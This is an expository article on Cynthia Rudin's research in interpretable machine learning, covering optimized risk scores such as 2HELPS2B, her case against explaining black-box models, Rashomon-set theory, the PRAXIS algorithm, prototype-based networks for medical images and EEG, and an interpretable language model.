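Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can ruin a good model. If a model gives each of five symptoms a weight of 0.4, someone with all five has a total of 2, which may mean a high risk. But every weight rounds to 0, so the symptoms add nothing to the score. Multiplying the weights by a constant before rounding can help, but it does not guarantee the best possible scoring system.

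Berk Ustun, Rudin's doctoral student at MIT, worked with her on a way to choose the whole numbers directly. In the version they published as *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2019), the computer looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of items with nonzero points),

where sᵢ = λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ is patient i's total, including a fixed starting value λ₀. Each xᵢⱼ records whether the patient has finding j, and each λⱼ is the number of points for it, which must be a whole number in a small range such as −5 to 5. The outcome yᵢ is +1 if the patient had a seizure, for example, and −1 if not.

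The first part of the formula is the average penalty for poor predictions, which is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The second part adds a penalty of C for each item in the score, so an item is included only if it improves the predictions enough. A total score of s corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

There are too many combinations of points to try them all, so Ustun and Rudin's algorithm rules out large groups by calculating a limit on how good any score in the group could be. If it runs to the end, it proves that no other score within the chosen constraints has a lower value of the formula, but if it stops early, it reports how much the score might still be improved.

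### A patient in intensive care

The best-known score from this work is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in seriously ill hospital patients. Many of these seizures cause no visible movement, so doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and hospitals cannot monitor every patient for days. The neurologist Aaron Struck developed the score with Ustun, Rudin and other colleagues from 5,427 EEG recordings, and they published it in 2017, after Rudin had moved to Duke.

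A hypothetical patient had a seizure before she arrived in intensive care. Her EEG shows regular discharges on one side of the brain that occur less than twice a second, with faster activity on top of them.

| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Separate, occasional epilepsy-like discharges | 1 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 | 1 |
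| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

The published risks are about 5 percent for a total of 0, 12 percent for 1, 27 percent for 2, 50 percent for 3, 73 percent for 4, 88 percent for 5, and above 95 percent for 6 or 7. These figures follow from the formula with a starting value of −3, so this patient's total of 3 gives a risk of 1/(1 + e⁰), or 50 percent. If a doctor learned that the report of her earlier seizure was a mistake, he could subtract one point, and her risk would fall to 27 percent. If the EEG instead later showed the brief bursts in the last row, her total would rise from 3 to 5 and her risk to 88 percent.

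The researchers cross-validated the score by repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it ranked a patient who had a seizure above one who did not about 82 percent of the time. In a 2020 study, Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 other patients. They concluded that an hour of EEG was enough for patients with 0 points, while those with 1 point needed about 12 hours and those with 2 or more at least 24.

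Hospitals can use these times to decide who needs the monitoring equipment most. A doctor can check the addition at a glance, but five of the six items depend on someone reading the EEG correctly, and checking those takes a trained reader and the original recording.

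## Duke: the case against black boxes and the lab today

Soon after Rudin moved to Duke, researchers began to make black boxes seem more acceptable by adding post-hoc explanations to them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this was the wrong remedy. A journal published the paper in 2019, and it remains the fullest statement of her position. The argument has four steps:

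1. If an explanation always matched the black box, it could replace the black box.
2. If it sometimes fails to match, people cannot trust it, and it gives them no reason to trust the black box.
3. For many high-stakes problems, an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box.
4. People should therefore use the interpretable model.

### Can people trust an explanation?

Rudin summarizes the first two steps as "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with a black box on 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a defendant cannot tell which group his case is in.

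Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so a court could still be misled if it ran both models on every case and discarded the explanation whenever they disagreed. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a rule that uses race could imitate the program fairly well. A court relying on that rule would tell a black defendant that the program predicted his arrest because of his race, although the program never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a risk score that many American courts use, of depending on race.

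Explanations can also be too vague to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

In 2018, the law scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues defended a more modest kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the decision, for example that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the black box again with the lower figure. So an explanation can be exactly right even if it can't replace the model. The first step of Rudin's argument leaves out this possibility.

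Rudin replies that the smallest change that matters may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual explanation does not help anyone combine the prediction with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. These are good reasons to call a counterfactual incomplete, but not false.

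Rudin acknowledges that explanations can help find faults. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. Even a post-hoc explanation, she writes, would have exposed the problem. Her argument is strongest against explanations given to a defendant or a patient as the actual reasons for a decision.

### Is the interpretable model as accurate?

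Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward data, the list makes about as many mistakes of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

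The comparison is weaker evidence against complicated models than it appears, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin writes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret score. Her observation that standard machine-learning methods predict new offences about as well as interpretable ones is better evidence against complexity.

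A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO was a more direct test. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, found no difference in accuracy, and won a special prize. She also says that the algorithms for the New York manholes differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. The large improvement she remembers must therefore have come mostly from the corrections that readable models made possible.

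The best-known objection came before her paper, from Leo Breiman, the statistician who had devised arc-gv. He wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that he was judging simple models by weak examples. A linear model must change a person's predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, but the actual risk of a new offence falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each fact about the person, can follow that pattern and still fit on a sheet of paper. Breiman's own decision-tree program, CART, chose one split at a time without revising earlier ones, whereas modern computers can search directly for the best small tree.

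She replies partly by counting more models as simple. That is reasonable if people can read the curves, but it means that she and Breiman were partly answering different questions. She also limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where two people with identical records may have different outcomes. Photographs lack this noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

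### From accuracy to policy

If two models are equally accurate, the readable one has practical advantages. Clerks make typing errors, and if each of 130 COMPAS entries has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check three rules much more easily than 130 entries.

But a company can sell a secret model more easily than three rules that anyone can copy. Some companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a good score should be safe to publish, because people should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores. She thinks only policy can overcome the profit motive, and suggests two possible rules. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker rule would make sellers of black boxes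 report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to prove that a better model exists. A seller could, however, make only a half-hearted attempt at the alternative. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work, and that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build. She thinks the extra effort is justified when an error could harm someone, and writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

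### Why noise leaves many good models

Her failure to find such a problem could reflect the problems she happened to choose, so Rudin's group has looked for a mathematical reason. It starts from the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model f of a given kind that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε,

where L is a model's error and ε is a small tolerance. If the best decision tree is wrong on 20 percent of cases and ε is one percentage point, every tree with an error of up to 21 percent is in the set. Breiman named the effect after the Japanese film *Rashomon*. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set.

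*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps by which noise leads an analyst to simple models.

Noise makes the error more variable. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of cases and chance then flips 20 percent of the outcomes, the model becomes wrong on 26 percent. The variance of its error on a single case, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The basic theorem assumes that each outcome flips independently with the same probability, below one half. The researchers also prove versions in which some groups are noisier than others.

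**Training results become a poorer guide to new cases.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by no more than

(2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ))

for every model in R, the Rashomon set defined by error on new cases. Here n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in R, and σ² is the largest variance among them. If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.19 and nothing else changes, the second term grows by nearly half. This is only an upper limit, so it allows a larger gap without proving that there will be one. In the group's experiments on four real datasets, however, the gap did grow with noise.

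The analyst sees the gap through cross-validation and chooses a simpler kind of model. In the same experiments, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.

**Good models make up a larger share of simple models than of complex ones.** Adding a level to decision trees increases the number of possible trees much faster than the number of good ones. The proof of this assumes yes-or-no features and fully grown trees. It also requires that every leaf of a good tree classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that there be enough features so useless that no tree built only from them is good. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio or a close variant of it fell as the trees or linear models became more complex.

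If many models are good, some of them are likely to be simpler. This requires that simple models can approximate complicated ones, as a smooth curve can run close to a slightly wiggly one.

The ratio rises in the final step partly because the analyst has switched to a smaller collection of models, so the rise does not show that noise creates more good ones. In a better test of this, Semenova and colleagues kept the collection fixed, at sparse trees of depth 4, and flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets. The number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average.

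Rudin told AIhub that her group has several proofs that hold "under very general conditions", and that she wanted proofs because people find them harder to dispute than experiments. In the 2023 paper, Rudin and her coauthors are more cautious, acknowledging that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They also warn that the results may not carry over to the exponential loss, which AdaBoost minimizes, because a single extreme case could then determine which models count as good. The theory gives a good reason to look for a simple model when outcomes are noisy, but it cannot guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset.

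### Finding the whole set

Having many equally accurate models also creates a problem, because they can differ greatly in fairness and in their predictions for individuals, as Rudin and her co-authors point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024).

Whether an applicant gets a loan might therefore depend on which good model the bank happens to pick.

Rudin proposes giving people all the good models and letting them choose openly. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she argued in a keynote that returning only one model is a basic flaw in an algorithm. If a doctor objects to that model, the analyst has to adjust the settings and train again. With the whole set, the doctor can filter out every model that breaks a medical rule. Researchers can also check whether a fact matters in all the good models or only in some.

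Finding all the good decision trees is difficult because there are so many candidates. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds nearly all the good ones without searching every possibility.

PRAXIS scores each tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, so lower is better. Suppose a good tree can score at most 103. For each possible first split, a quick method builds a reasonable tree for each side. If these score 60 on the left and 42 on the right, the total is 102, so PRAXIS keeps the split. It then searches the left side for every subtree that scores no more than 103 − 42 = 61. If it finds one that scores 57, it can raise the limit on the right to 103 − 57 = 46 and search there, and so on down the tree.

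If the quick trees had totaled 104, PRAXIS would have dropped the split, even if a slower search could have found a pair totaling 102. PRAXIS can therefore miss good trees, but it never returns a tree above the limit.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD, an exact method | Share of good trees found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 100 percent |
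| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours | 100 percent |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | 100 percent |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Not finished in 90 hours | Unknown |

These figures are for trees of depth 5 with an objective value within 3 percent of the best. With a smaller penalty for leaves, the average share found was lower on some datasets, but always above 98 percent. The researchers could measure this share only where an exact method finished, so the evidence is weakest for the largest problems, where PRAXIS is most useful.

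### This looks like that

Short lists of rules do not work for images, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's alternative is a neural network that compares a new image with past cases. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and other members of her group developed the best-known version, "This looks like that", and tested it on photographs of birds. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training images, called prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and uses a weighted sum of the scores to identify the species. Because the network calculates its answer from these comparisons, they show how it reached that answer, which a post-hoc explanation may fail to do.

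Alina Barnett, then Rudin's student, started the group's work on mammograms. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and Tao, 2021) describes a network that classifies the edge of a breast mass, as radiologists do, before predicting whether the mass is malignant. It classified the edges as accurately as a black box trained on the same data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested the network on 265 women from two outside sources. It still focused on the relevant parts of the mass, so a doctor could see what it was using, but it classified the edges less accurately than before, as did the black boxes.

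The group's EEG study also tested whether such a network helps people. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 intensive-care patients in Boston. Experts and trained raters had sorted the recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other", and the majority vote counted as the right answer. The network compares a new recording with typical ones from each category and with some that fall between two categories.

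Eight medical workers, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Half had the network's help the first time and half the second. The help was a similar past recording and a chart of the network's predictions. With it, average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent and all eight improved, but they took 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

The improvement is large, but the study doesn't show that interpretability caused it, because nobody received the predictions without the similar recording. The researchers had also chosen recordings on which the experts largely agreed. The network distinguished the patterns better than SPaRCNet, an earlier black box, although its training started from SPaRCNet's weights. The new network's average chance of ranking a recording with a given pattern above one without it fell from 91 to 85 percent on 1,500 recordings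 from another hospital.

These networks are also harder to follow than a points list. A doctor can see which past case the network rated as similar and how much the similarity counted, but a neural network still calculates that similarity. The doctor has to judge whether the two recordings are alike in a way that matters.

### The lab and its people

Rudin's group was called the Prediction Analysis Lab at MIT, according to a VideoLectures biography from that time, and she kept the name at Duke. MLconf noted that its main focus was already interpretable machine learning. By April 2023, Quanta Magazine was calling it the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab.

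Barnett finished her PhD with Rudin in September 2023 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Chen had moved to the University of Maine by 2024, when he worked with the group again on *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), which presents a mammogram network designed to compare both broad areas and fine details. Jiachang Liu, another former doctoral student, was a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell in 2025, according to his biography for the optimisation conference ICCOPT 2025.

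Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has worked with Rudin since at least 2017, when they published CORELS with other colleagues. She also co-wrote the PRAXIS paper and *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026), which describes trees designed to pick out the highest-risk patients in as few questions as possible. The neurologist Brandon Westover works with the lab on EEGs, and Joseph Lo works with it on mammograms.

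In August 2026 Rudin told AIhub that some of her students were finding faster ways to calculate Rashomon sets, and others were proving that simple models exist under different kinds of noise. Another group works on PaCMAP, a program that draws complicated data as a flat map. A scientist with hundreds of measurements on each cell, for example, can plot every cell as a dot and look for clusters. People download it more than 25,000 times a month.

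The breast-cancer project began with a black box that predicted cancer years ahead from mammograms. By studying it, Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which doctors had not recognised as an early sign of cancer. The team then built a simpler model around this asymmetry. According to INFORMS, it performed "nearly as well", so interpretability may have slightly reduced accuracy in this case.

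As a child, Rudin wanted to be a composer, and her lab now works on music-writing programs that composers can understand and adjust. She told Quanta Magazine about an earlier program by her student Stephen Hahn, which writes four-part harmony using music theory, without a neural network.

### Where she accepts black boxes

Rudin doesn't object to black boxes when mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labelling photographs of dogs. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a primer she co-wrote, makes the same distinction and lists handwriting recognition among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed. She also accepts a black box if a person can check and correct its output, for example when it outlines the organs on a medical scan. A doctor can compare the outline with the scan straight away, but a judge cannot check a prediction that someone will commit a crime next year.

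In 2023 Rudin told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had changed her mind about this, and that "even for low-stakes decisions it seems we need" interpretability. She had run a student team that made an earlier language model, GPT-2, write limericks by forcing its words into a template. ChatGPT could rhyme without such help, but nobody could easily find out why it sometimes produced something offensive. She worried that models people cannot understand are harder to control, and so more likely to spread dangerous misinformation. In 2026 she again told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine where errors matter little. The two views are compatible if a badly chosen advertisement does little harm but a text generator used by millions can do a great deal.

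In the same 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin said that nobody can build an interpretable alternative to ChatGPT yet, because researchers have not worked out what it would mean for a large language model to be interpretable.

That month, the company Guide Labs proposed one answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The team compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand and used it to label over a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. They then trained the model to express its internal state partly through these concepts before choosing each token. Each possible token's score is the exact sum of contributions from the known concepts and from a remainder that the list does not cover. Users can see which concepts raised a score and can strengthen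 or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The system also traces its output to parts of the prompt and to similar training data.

On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differed in training. In smaller experiments that isolate it better, the company compared models with and without the concept layer and found a small penalty that did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold.

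A person can check the whole calculation in Rudin's scoring systems, but not in Steerling-8B, where a large neural network still computes how strongly each concept applies and part of the score comes from the unlabelled remainder. Steerling-8B is closer to her case-based networks, in which people can read only the last stage of the reasoning.
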